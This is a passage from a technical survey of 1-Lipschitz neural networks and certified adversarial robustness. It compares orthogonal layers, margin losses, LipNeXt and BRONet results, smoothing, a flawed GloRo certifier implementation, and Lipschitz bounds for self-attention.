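The proof builds the approximation by taking maxima and minima of functions in the family. Let f be the target and ε the permitted error. For each pair of points x and y, the family contains a function that agrees with f at both. For a fixed x, the function for each y lies above f − ε in some neighbourhood of y, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole set. The maximum of the functions for those neighbourhoods lies above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x. There is such a maximum for every x, and the minimum of a suitable finite selection of them is within ε of f everywhere.

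GroupSort networks meet both conditions under suitable constraints. A single linear layer can pass through any two permitted values. Running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs gives their maximum. However, stacking two weight matrices of spectral norm one can produce a matrix of norm √2, so Anil and colleagues use other constraints. Each row of the first matrix has Euclidean length at most one, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices sum to at most one. Stacked matrices still satisfy these limits. The resulting theorem covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, but its networks differ from those used in practice, which constrain spectral norms. Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for spectral-norm-constrained networks, although in experiments they found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

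ReLU regains this ability when the network has residual connections. A CPL layer with one input, one hidden unit and weight 1 computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. With two inputs and the weight row (−1, 1)/√2, the layer computes MaxMin. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) use this to prove that networks of such layers can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The networks can also exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, since every such function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions plus constants.

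Brau and colleagues take this as evidence that residual connections are sufficient for expressive power. But Murari and colleagues place no norm limit on the first linear map in this theorem, and require only that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Their construction computes all the flat pieces in the first layer, and stacking k rows of length one can give a matrix with spectral norm √k. They say that their theorem does not cover existing implementations, which limit this first matrix to norm one. They suggest leaving the matrix unconstrained and penalising steep gradients during training, which gives up the strict guarantee.

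The paper also proposes an architecture with explicit limits on every layer. It carries a copy of the input through the network and calculates the flat pieces one at a time, keeping a running minimum and maximum. For d inputs, it needs only d + 3 units per layer, however many pieces the function has, but the depth grows with the number of pieces. The paper is theoretical and does not test this architecture.

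These theorems mostly concern functions with one output, but a classifier has one logit per class. Anil and colleagues extend their result to several outputs in the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, Murari and colleagues can approximate vector-valued functions, but the networks they use to do so need not be 1-Lipschitz. The theorems also do not guarantee that training will find a good approximation. The MaxMin networks in the cone experiment fell short even though MaxMin and FullSort are equally expressive in principle.

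### Measured costs

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven convolutional layers with the same architecture, loss and MaxMin activation. They tuned each layer separately and gave each network 24 hours on one A100 GPU. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for whichever size had the highest certified robust accuracy (CRA). The radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, equivalent to changing every colour value by 0.65 of a grey level.

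In the second column, c is the number of channels, k the kernel width, s the image width and t the number of iterations. The entries show how the extra work on the weights grows, without constant factors.

| Layer | Extra work per training step | Work at inference | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | c³k⁴ | One convolution | 73.7% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | One convolution | 74.6% | 61.5% |
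| Cayley | s²c³ | Fourier transforms | 74.2% | 61.1% |
| LOT | s²c³t | Fourier transforms | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| SLL | c³k⁴ | Two convolutions | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| CPL | s²c²k² | Two convolutions | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| SOC | c²k²t | About 12 convolutions | 76.9% | 66.3% |

The methods differed far more in time and memory use than in accuracy. CPL trained only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC about three times slower, while Cayley, LOT and BCOP took much longer. LOT's largest network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Cayley and LOT also need more memory at inference, because they store a separate matrix for every frequency. The largest networks often did worse than the next size down because they completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours.

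The ranking also depended on the dataset. LOT had the highest CRA on Tiny ImageNet, at 21.9%. On Imagenette, which has larger images, CPL reached 82.4% and SOC 78.4%. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL as the best overall compromise, SOC where computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where inference must be fast.

Layers with a skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the others. Prach and colleagues expected that AOL, CPL and SLL might suffer from vanishing gradients, as in the ten-layer example, because they allow singular values below one, but found no sign of this. A likely reason is that these layers are nearly orthogonal after training, as Hu and colleagues report.

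The 2024 comparison omits several newer methods, so its ranking no longer shows which layers perform best. One omitted method orthogonalises θ through a Cholesky decomposition, which factors θᵀθ into a triangular matrix and its transpose and avoids the matrix square root used in LOT. The comparison also omits BRO and the optimiser-based training of LipNeXt.

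## Certified image classifiers from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

In the 2024 comparison of layers, the best 1-Lipschitz network reached a CRA of 66.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. By 2026, Hu and colleagues had raised that figure to 81.7%. They also trained certified classifiers with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The gain came only partly from better layers; the rest came from losses that encourage large margins, bigger networks and millions of computer-generated training images.

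### Losses that aim for a margin

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image at radius ε only if the margin exceeds √2 ε, which is about 0.2 for ε = 36/255 and 1.41 for ε = 1. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, has no target margin. It is the negative logarithm of the true class's softmax probability, which is the exponential of that class's logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

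An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits. The probabilities for correctly classified images then approach one, their loss almost vanishes, and training concentrates on the remaining errors. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its logits. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the true class a probability of only 55%, so an image that is already certified influences training almost as much as one that is still misclassified.

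The usual remedy adds two adjustable numbers, an offset m and a temperature t:

loss = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m e_y)/t), y),

where e_y has a 1 in the position of the true class y and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting m from the true logit means that the true class must win by more than m before the loss becomes small. Brau and colleagues give √2 Lε, the margin that the certificate requires, as a typical offset. The offset goes back to the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature in 2022.

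The next table shows how strongly the loss pushes the margin upwards in the two-class case, measured by how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin.

| Loss | Misclassified, margin −0.2 | Just certified, margin 0.2 | Far from the boundary, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy (t = 1, m = 0) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Low temperature (t = 0.1, m = 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| Low temperature and offset (t = 0.1, m = 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

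A low temperature alone concentrates training on errors, but the loss gradient becomes small before images reach the required margin. The offset changes the margin at which this happens. As t approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss, which is m minus the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, or zero if that lead exceeds m. Higher temperatures improve CRA at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more, because training keeps enlarging margins that are already wide at the expense of difficult images.

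### GloRo

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the classifier's output. Their design, GloRo, adds one logit for an extra class, written ⊥, which means "cannot certify". If j is the class with the largest logit, and Kᵢ is a Lipschitz bound for logit i, then

F_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of Fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

The extra logit is the highest value that a rival could reach, relative to the winner, after a change of length ε. If the winning logit is still larger, the prediction is certified. A tighter version replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits, which is at most √2 L. Suppose the top two logits are 1.0 and 0.7 and ε is 36/255. Using √2 L with L = 1, the extra logit is about 0.9 and the image is certified. With L = 2, it is about 1.1 and the classifier outputs ⊥.

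Training uses cross-entropy over the classes including ⊥, which is never the correct label. The layers are unconstrained. Power iteration estimates their spectral norms, and the product of these norms gives the Lipschitz bound. Because the logit for ⊥ depends on this bound, training can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering the bound. Leino and colleagues got better results from a second loss, which adds to the ordinary cross-entropy a term measuring how far the probabilities shift when ⊥ is included.

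Leino and colleagues also addressed the objection that one constant for the whole input space is too pessimistic. They proved that if a classifier certifies a finite set of images with local constants, some other function certifies the same images with a global one. Two certified images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. The function can be built by assigning every point to its nearest image and outputting the distance to the closest boundary between differently labelled regions. This distance never changes faster than the input moves, and the separation between images ensures that each lies more than ε from such a boundary. Like the construction of Huster and colleagues, the function memorises the data, and Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find anything like it.

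GloRo reached a CRA of 63% on MNIST at a radius of ε = 1.58, several points above earlier methods. That radius is large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 14 grey levels.

### LiResNet and BRONet

Kai Hu, Andy Zou and the GloRo team introduced LiResNet in 2023 to make certified networks deeper. Its residual blocks are linear until the activation, so power iteration can estimate the Lipschitz constant of x + Wx as a single map. This avoids the general bound of 1 + ‖W‖, which can be far too high. For example, if W halves every vector and reverses its direction, the general bound is 1.5 but the block's true constant is 0.5. The loss penalises the product of the block constants.

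LiResNet was introduced with a loss called EMMA (efficient margin maximisation). GloRo's extra class reflects only the wrong class that could most easily overtake the correct one, and a fixed offset requires the same lead over every class. EMMA adjusts the logits of all the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy, by amounts that vary from image to image. According to Brau and colleagues, it requires a large radius against the competing class that is actually close, rather than uniformly against all classes.

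A different problem is that a constrained network may be unable to give every image a wide margin. One earlier loss, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy, so it rewards extra margin at the same rate however wide the margin already is. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that this wastes the network's limited capacity. Their logit annealing loss is

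−T (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the true class's probability after applying an offset and a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies with a wide margin. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9.

Lai and colleagues support the argument with a theorem that a low-capacity family of networks cannot achieve a low margin loss on every dataset. The theorem bounds capacity by the average length of an image times L/τ, where τ is the margin scale. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 30, so for realistic margins the resulting lower bound on the loss is negative, which is uninformative because the loss always lies between 0 and 1.

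The experimental evidence for logit annealing is better. In a comparison of three losses, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied more with certificate regularisation (variance 0.100) than with annealing (0.080). Lai and colleagues combined logit annealing with block reflector (BRO) layers in a network called BRONet, and measured the effect of each change on ImageNet at ε = 36/255.

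| Network | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| With logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% |
| With a length-preserving pooling layer as well | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| With BRO layers as well (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% |

The loss contributed more than half of the rise in CRA, and the orthogonal layers less than a quarter. On CIFAR-10, the loss raised BRONet's CRA at 36/255 from 70.2% to 70.6% but lowered it at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

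### LipNeXt

Orthogonal convolutions require a lot of extra computation, which kept most certified networks below about 100 million parameters. LipNeXt uses no convolutions. It trains square orthogonal matrices directly, with the update rule described in the previous section, and moves information between pixels by shifting channels.

A LipNeXt block receives an image-like array X with C channels at every pixel and computes

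Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here p is a learned number for each pixel position, which lets later operations depend on where a pixel lies. R and M are C × C orthogonal matrices applied at each pixel, b is a bias and σ is the activation. S shifts some of the channels by one pixel and has no weights. In one dimension, it turns the values (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) of a shifted channel into (a₄, a₁, a₂, a₃), so each pixel holds its neighbour's value. In two dimensions, one group of channels moves in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place. R differs from block to block, so each block shifts different combinations of channels. Without S, RᵀR would reduce to the identity and the pixels would never interact.

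Every step has a Lipschitz constant of one, including the shift, which only rearranges numbers. The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 it can represent MaxMin. Rotating a pair (x, y) by 45 degrees gives (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, and taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the maximum and minimum. After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all pixels, which is also 1-Lipschitz, and uses these lengths to classify the image.

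Hu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255. CRA was 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted, and 53.6% with none shifted. Shifting every channel may have done worse than shifting a quarter because no channel then kept its original location. Removing the position numbers reduced CRA to 72.1%. The default β of 0.75 was half a point better than MaxMin.

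To stabilise training further, the optimiser returns to an earlier set of weights every few updates and moves only halfway to the current ones. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break the constraint (the average of I and −I is zero), so the method instead halves the accumulated exponent and applies the exponential once. CRA fell by 0.8 points without this step, and by 0.9 points without the reset of the singular values after each pass through the data.

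A LipNeXt network of 32 blocks with C = 4,096 has about 1.07 billion weights in its orthogonal matrices. On eight H100 GPUs, it took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt is faster partly because it can train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at higher precision, and LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16.

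To study scaling, Hu and colleagues used 400 of the ImageNet classes and ε = 1. Widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the second doubling of width helped slightly more than the first. Depth mattered less, with CRA at 26.2% for 32 blocks, 26.9% for 64 and 26.8% for 128. Size alone does not explain LipNeXt's results. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 36/255, LipNeXt reached 35.0% with 256 million parameters, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion reached only 23.2%.

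### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table compares the three designs on CIFAR-10, with figures from Hu and colleagues and from Lai and colleagues. Neither group tests CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, so the last column gives results at the largest radius they report, 108/255 (about 0.42).

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
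| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

At similar size and with the same data, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at the smaller radius and 3.4 at the larger. Among networks trained without generated images, an older AOL network still has the best certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

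The ImageNet figures come from Hu and colleagues, who trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius. LiResNet++ is a 2024 revision of LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 model | CRA, 36/255 | Clean, ε = 1 model | CRA, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
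| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt leads LiResNet by eight points at ε = 1, but has 40 times as many parameters. At ε = 36/255, it leads BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, with 23 times as many parameters, although LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet without generated images.

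The same radius is also a weaker guarantee on larger images. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a radius of 36/255 is equivalent to changing every value by 0.09 of a grey level, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10. To match the CIFAR-10 guarantee by this measure, an ImageNet classifier needs a radius of about 1, and the best CRA at that radius is 22.4%.

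Unconstrained networks are much more accurate on unperturbed images. ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that influenced LipNeXt, classifies about 84% of ImageNet test images correctly with 89 million parameters, 27 points more than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, wide residual networks have reached about 96% since 2016. The best LipNeXt trained without generated images is 11 points below that, and the best one trained with them is about 3 points below.

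### Generated training images

As LipNeXt models trained only on CIFAR-10 grew larger, their clean accuracy rose but their CRA eventually fell, a form of overfitting. To counter overfitting, Hu and colleagues, like others before them, added training images generated by a diffusion model. Adding four million images raised LiResNet's CRA on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1%. Adding one million raised its CRA on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, from 40.2% to 48.4%. On ImageNet, adding two million raised BRONet's CRA by only 3.1 points.

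On CIFAR-10, generated training images mattered more than the choice of layer. Lai and colleagues put seven types of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained each version with generated images. CRA at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 78.1%, although memory limits forced some of the orthogonal versions to use fewer layers.

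The benefit of adding data will probably not continue indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of CRA. Adding four million generated images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, but LiResNet gained only 8 points, not the 30 or so expected at that rate. Either the rate falls as the dataset grows or generated images help less than real ones.

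### Comparison with smoothing and adversarial training

Randomized smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier chooses a given class after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the input x, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, whatever classifier lies underneath. If the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

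(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With s = 0.5 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16. The noise makes the classifier smooth, so the underlying network needs no Lipschitz constraint and can be as accurate as current methods allow.

This gives smoothing much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at ε = 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before passing the image to a pretrained classifier. The best LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at less than a third of that radius. But Hu and colleagues say that estimating p₁ and p₂ takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. A smoothing certificate can also be false, though the probability is usually below 0.1%.

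Adversarial training gives higher measured robustness on CIFAR-10 but no certificate. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, using 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their attacks could change every colour value by up to 8 grey levels, which gives a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. LipNeXt's CRA of 81.7% covers only changes of length up to 0.14, so it does not show greater robustness. At a length of 0.42, its CRA falls to 55.8%. The Euclidean limit of 0.14 does allow some changes that Bartoldson's attacks could not make, such as changing a single value by 36 grey levels.

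Bartoldson and colleagues' figure may also overstate robustness, because a stronger attack could lower the figure. They extrapolate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

### Certified segmentation

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extended Lipschitz certificates to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel of an image. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. Certifying pixels one by one would be too pessimistic, because an attacker has to change the predicted classes of many pixels with the same perturbation.

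A perturbation of length ε moves the network's whole output by at most Lε, and this limited movement has to be divided among the pixels. Misclassifying a set of pixels with certified radii r₁, r₂ and so on therefore requires

r₁² + r₂² + … ≤ ε².

To find the largest number of pixels that could change, one sorts them by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squared radii until the total exceeds ε². If the smallest radii are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 and ε is 0.1, the first two squares add up to 0.0061 and the third brings the total to 0.0125, so at most two pixels can change. This count is conservative, since there may be no input change that produces the required output.

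Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and compared it with SegCertify, a smoothing method, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The accuracy in the table is the certified share of correctly classified pixels. They ran SegCertify on only 100 images because it is slow.

| Method | ε | Certified pixel accuracy | Network evaluations per image | Time per image |
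|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.1 | 81.8% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

SegCertify's accuracy at the smaller radius fell to 53.5% with 60 evaluations. Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network on a dataset of pet photographs, and smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give the better result. They concede that it is hard for Lipschitz networks to match smoothing that uses many samples or a diffusion model.

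The radii are small for images of this size. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image, alters each value by about a seventieth of a grey level. In a test on finding polyps in endoscopy images, the certificate at ε = 0.1 guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

### Certificates that are false

The certificate is proved for exact values, but software computes it from approximations. Power iteration, for example, underestimates the spectral norm if it stops early, which makes the certified radii too large. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 0.5 from the previous section, starting from the vector (1, 0), the first two estimates of the spectral norm are 1.458 and 1.996, both below the true value of 2.

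Gram iteration avoids this error. It repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its largest singular value, so computing it and then undoing the squaring gives a valid upper bound at every step. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are 2.062, 2.002 and 2.000004.

Some orthogonal layers can also exceed their stated Lipschitz limit. Lai and colleagues found that the Newton iteration in LOT can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix when the parameters are poorly conditioned, even with 64-bit numbers. A common weight initialization caused this failure. They also cite earlier work showing that SOC's truncated series can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above one. BRO avoids both problems by using a closed-form formula.

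Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo. The most serious was a bug in how it calculates the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights. To exploit it, they trained an MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the software began to report very small constants.

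The software then reported a CRA of 98.42% for the network at ε = 1.58, where GloRo's own record was 63%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that the software had certified. Anyone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness that the certifier would confirm.

Another programming error made the software certify, at any radius, any input whose logits were all equal, although the smallest change could break the tie. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw was numerical rounding, which reduced the computed Lipschitz constant to zero for networks with extremely small weights.

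Tobler and colleagues' remedy is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. It replaces floating-point numbers with exact fractions and power iteration with guaranteed upper bounds. It calculates the bounds once, after training, so checking each prediction takes little computation. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and some rounding problems remain outside the verified code.

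No comparable certifier exists for LipNeXt or BRONet. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's use of reduced precision makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. bfloat16 keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits, and the margin needed to certify at radius 36/255 is only 0.2. A more reliable procedure would compute upper bounds on the norms of the final weights in higher precision, and subtract a bound on the rounding error from each image's margin before certifying it.

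## Ordinary self-attention: no global bound, and the bounds that hold for limited inputs

None of the 1-Lipschitz classifiers in the previous section contains self-attention, the central layer of the transformers used in today's language models and many image models. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast near some inputs. A finite constant exists if the input vectors have limited length, and later work has established how fast this constant grows with the length and number of the vectors.

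### How dot-product attention works

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. A self-attention layer receives n of these vectors, x₁ to xₙ, and computes a weighted average of them for each token. The weights depend on two trained matrices, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, each with k rows and d columns. Together they give every pair of tokens a score,

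sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) / √k,

where the dot stands for the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Softmax then converts the scores of token i into attention weights,

Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

which are positive and add up to one. Token i "attends to" token j if Pᵢⱼ is large. A third trained matrix, the value matrix V, turns the weighted average into the output for token i:

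yᵢ = V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ).

It is convenient to combine the first two matrices into A = KᵀQ/√k, so that sᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀAxᵢ.

Real layers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices. The layer multiplies each head's output by a further matrix, that head's output matrix, and adds up the results. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the heads' constants, each multiplied by the spectral norm of that head's output matrix. The formulas below are for a single head.

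Unless stated otherwise, the bounds in this section use the Euclidean norm over all coordinates of all tokens. They describe how the output changes when the token vectors shift slightly. Swapping one word for another replaces its vector with a different one, which may be far away.

### Why no finite constant exists

Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and Q, K and V all equal 1. The score of two tokens is then their product xᵢxⱼ, and the output for token i changes with its own input at the rate

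∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) + Varᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the average of the tokens under token i's attention weights, and Varᵢ is their variance under the same weights. The variance appears because xᵢ is a factor in every score. A small increase in xᵢ raises the scores of large positive tokens and lowers those of large negative ones, so attention moves from the negative tokens to the positive ones. The further apart the tokens are, the faster the weights shift and the more each shift changes the average.

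If xᵢ = 0, every score of token i is zero and all its weights equal 1/n. The middle term vanishes, and the rate of change is 1/n plus the ordinary variance of the tokens. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so this variance has no upper limit. The Jacobian is therefore unbounded, and self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Take three tokens, 0, r and −r. Their variance is 2r²/3, so the derivative for the first token is (1 + 2r²)/3.

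| r | Derivative at the zero token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

With r = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to about 57.5.

Kim and colleagues extend the argument to vectors, multiple heads and every p-norm, the family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not produce a global bound. Kim and colleagues suggest that training could become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large. They conclude that standard attention is unsuitable for invertible networks, which need a known Lipschitz constant, and propose a replacement based on distances instead of dot products. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review from July 2026, still lists only local bounds for the standard layer.

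### The √n bound for tokens of limited length

A function with a continuous derivative has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed, bounded and convex set of inputs. For attention, it is enough to require that every token has length at most R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for such inputs the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

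where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. For a fixed R this has the form C√n, and for a fixed n it grows like R².

The proof splits the change in each output into three parts. Suppose the tokens move by small vectors δ₁ to δₙ. The output for token i then changes by V times the sum of:

- Σⱼ Pᵢⱼδⱼ, because the vectors in the average have moved;
- Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(xᵢᵀAᵀδⱼ), because the other tokens' keys have moved and altered the scores;
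- CᵢAδᵢ, because token i's own query has moved. Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights of token i, the counterpart of the variance in the scalar case.

Tokens inside a ball of radius R have a covariance matrix with norm at most R². This limits the third part to ‖A‖R²‖δᵢ‖, and a similar argument limits the second. Squaring the changes and summing them over all n outputs gives the bound. The proof produces n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1, which makes the bound about half as large when ‖A‖R² is large.

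The factor √n comes from the first two parts. Suppose V is the identity and all n tokens attend to the same token with weight one. If that token moves by a distance of 0.1, all n outputs move by 0.1. The Euclidean length of the combined change is 0.1√n, so the layer amplifies the change by √n, which is 32 for n = 1,024. If we instead measured the change by the largest movement of any one token, the amplification would be 1, because no output moves further than the input did.

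Castin and colleagues show that such inputs exist. Suppose A multiplies some unit vector u by a positive number λ. Put one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at Ru/2. The score of a short token is λR²/2 with the long token but only λR²/4 with another short one. If R is large enough, each short token therefore gives at least half its attention to the long token, and moving the long token moves all the others' outputs. With V equal to the identity, this gives a local Lipschitz constant of at least

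½ √(n − 1) for n up to 1 + exp(λR²/4).

If λ is negative, a similar construction puts the single token opposite the rest. Castin and colleagues found that the exponents that limit n are in the hundreds or higher in the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2. Since e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷, every realistic sequence is short enough for √n growth to be possible.

This is a worst case. If all n tokens are identical, changing the attention weights does not change the weighted average, so only the change in the tokens themselves affects the output. If V is the identity, the local Lipschitz constant is then 1 for any n.

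### Very long tokens

The bound grows like R², but at most inputs the derivative does not keep growing as the tokens get longer. In the example with tokens 0, r and −r, the zero token has equal scores with all three tokens for every r. Moving it to 0.1r breaks the tie. The derivative of its output is then 0.99 for r = 1 and 4.0 for r = 3, but only 0.009 for r = 10, compared with 67 at the tie. At r = 10, 99.99% of the token's attention weight is on r, so a small movement barely changes the weights.

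Castin and colleagues prove that this is typical. If each token in a sequence has a single highest score and all the vectors are multiplied by R, then as R grows, each token's attention concentrates on one token (possibly itself) exponentially fast. This outweighs the factor R² in the derivative, so the local constant approaches a value of at most ‖V‖√n, which does not depend on R. The exceptions are sequences with ties, which a random draw produces with probability zero. But attention can still be very steep near a tie, so a guarantee that covers every input with vectors of length R must include the R² factor.

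Castin and colleagues call the large-radius description oversimplified. In trained models, each token's attention is usually spread across several others, so some of the covariance remains.

### Very many tokens

The √n bound goes to infinity as the sequence gets longer, but another kind of bound does not depend on n. Self-attention without position information does not use the order of the tokens, so we can describe its input as a distribution of points in space and let n go to infinity. The distance between two distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance the points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

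Vuckovic and colleagues (2020) and Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) proved upper bounds of this type. In the version that Castin and colleagues derive from the 2023 work, the Lipschitz constant for tokens of length at most R is at most

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

This also bounds the ordinary Euclidean constant for every n, but it grows so fast with R that it is rarely useful. The table below compares it with the √n bound for ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1.

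| R | Many-token bound | Smaller than the √n bound if n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 58 |
| 2 | 39,000 | 7.7 million |
| 3 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |

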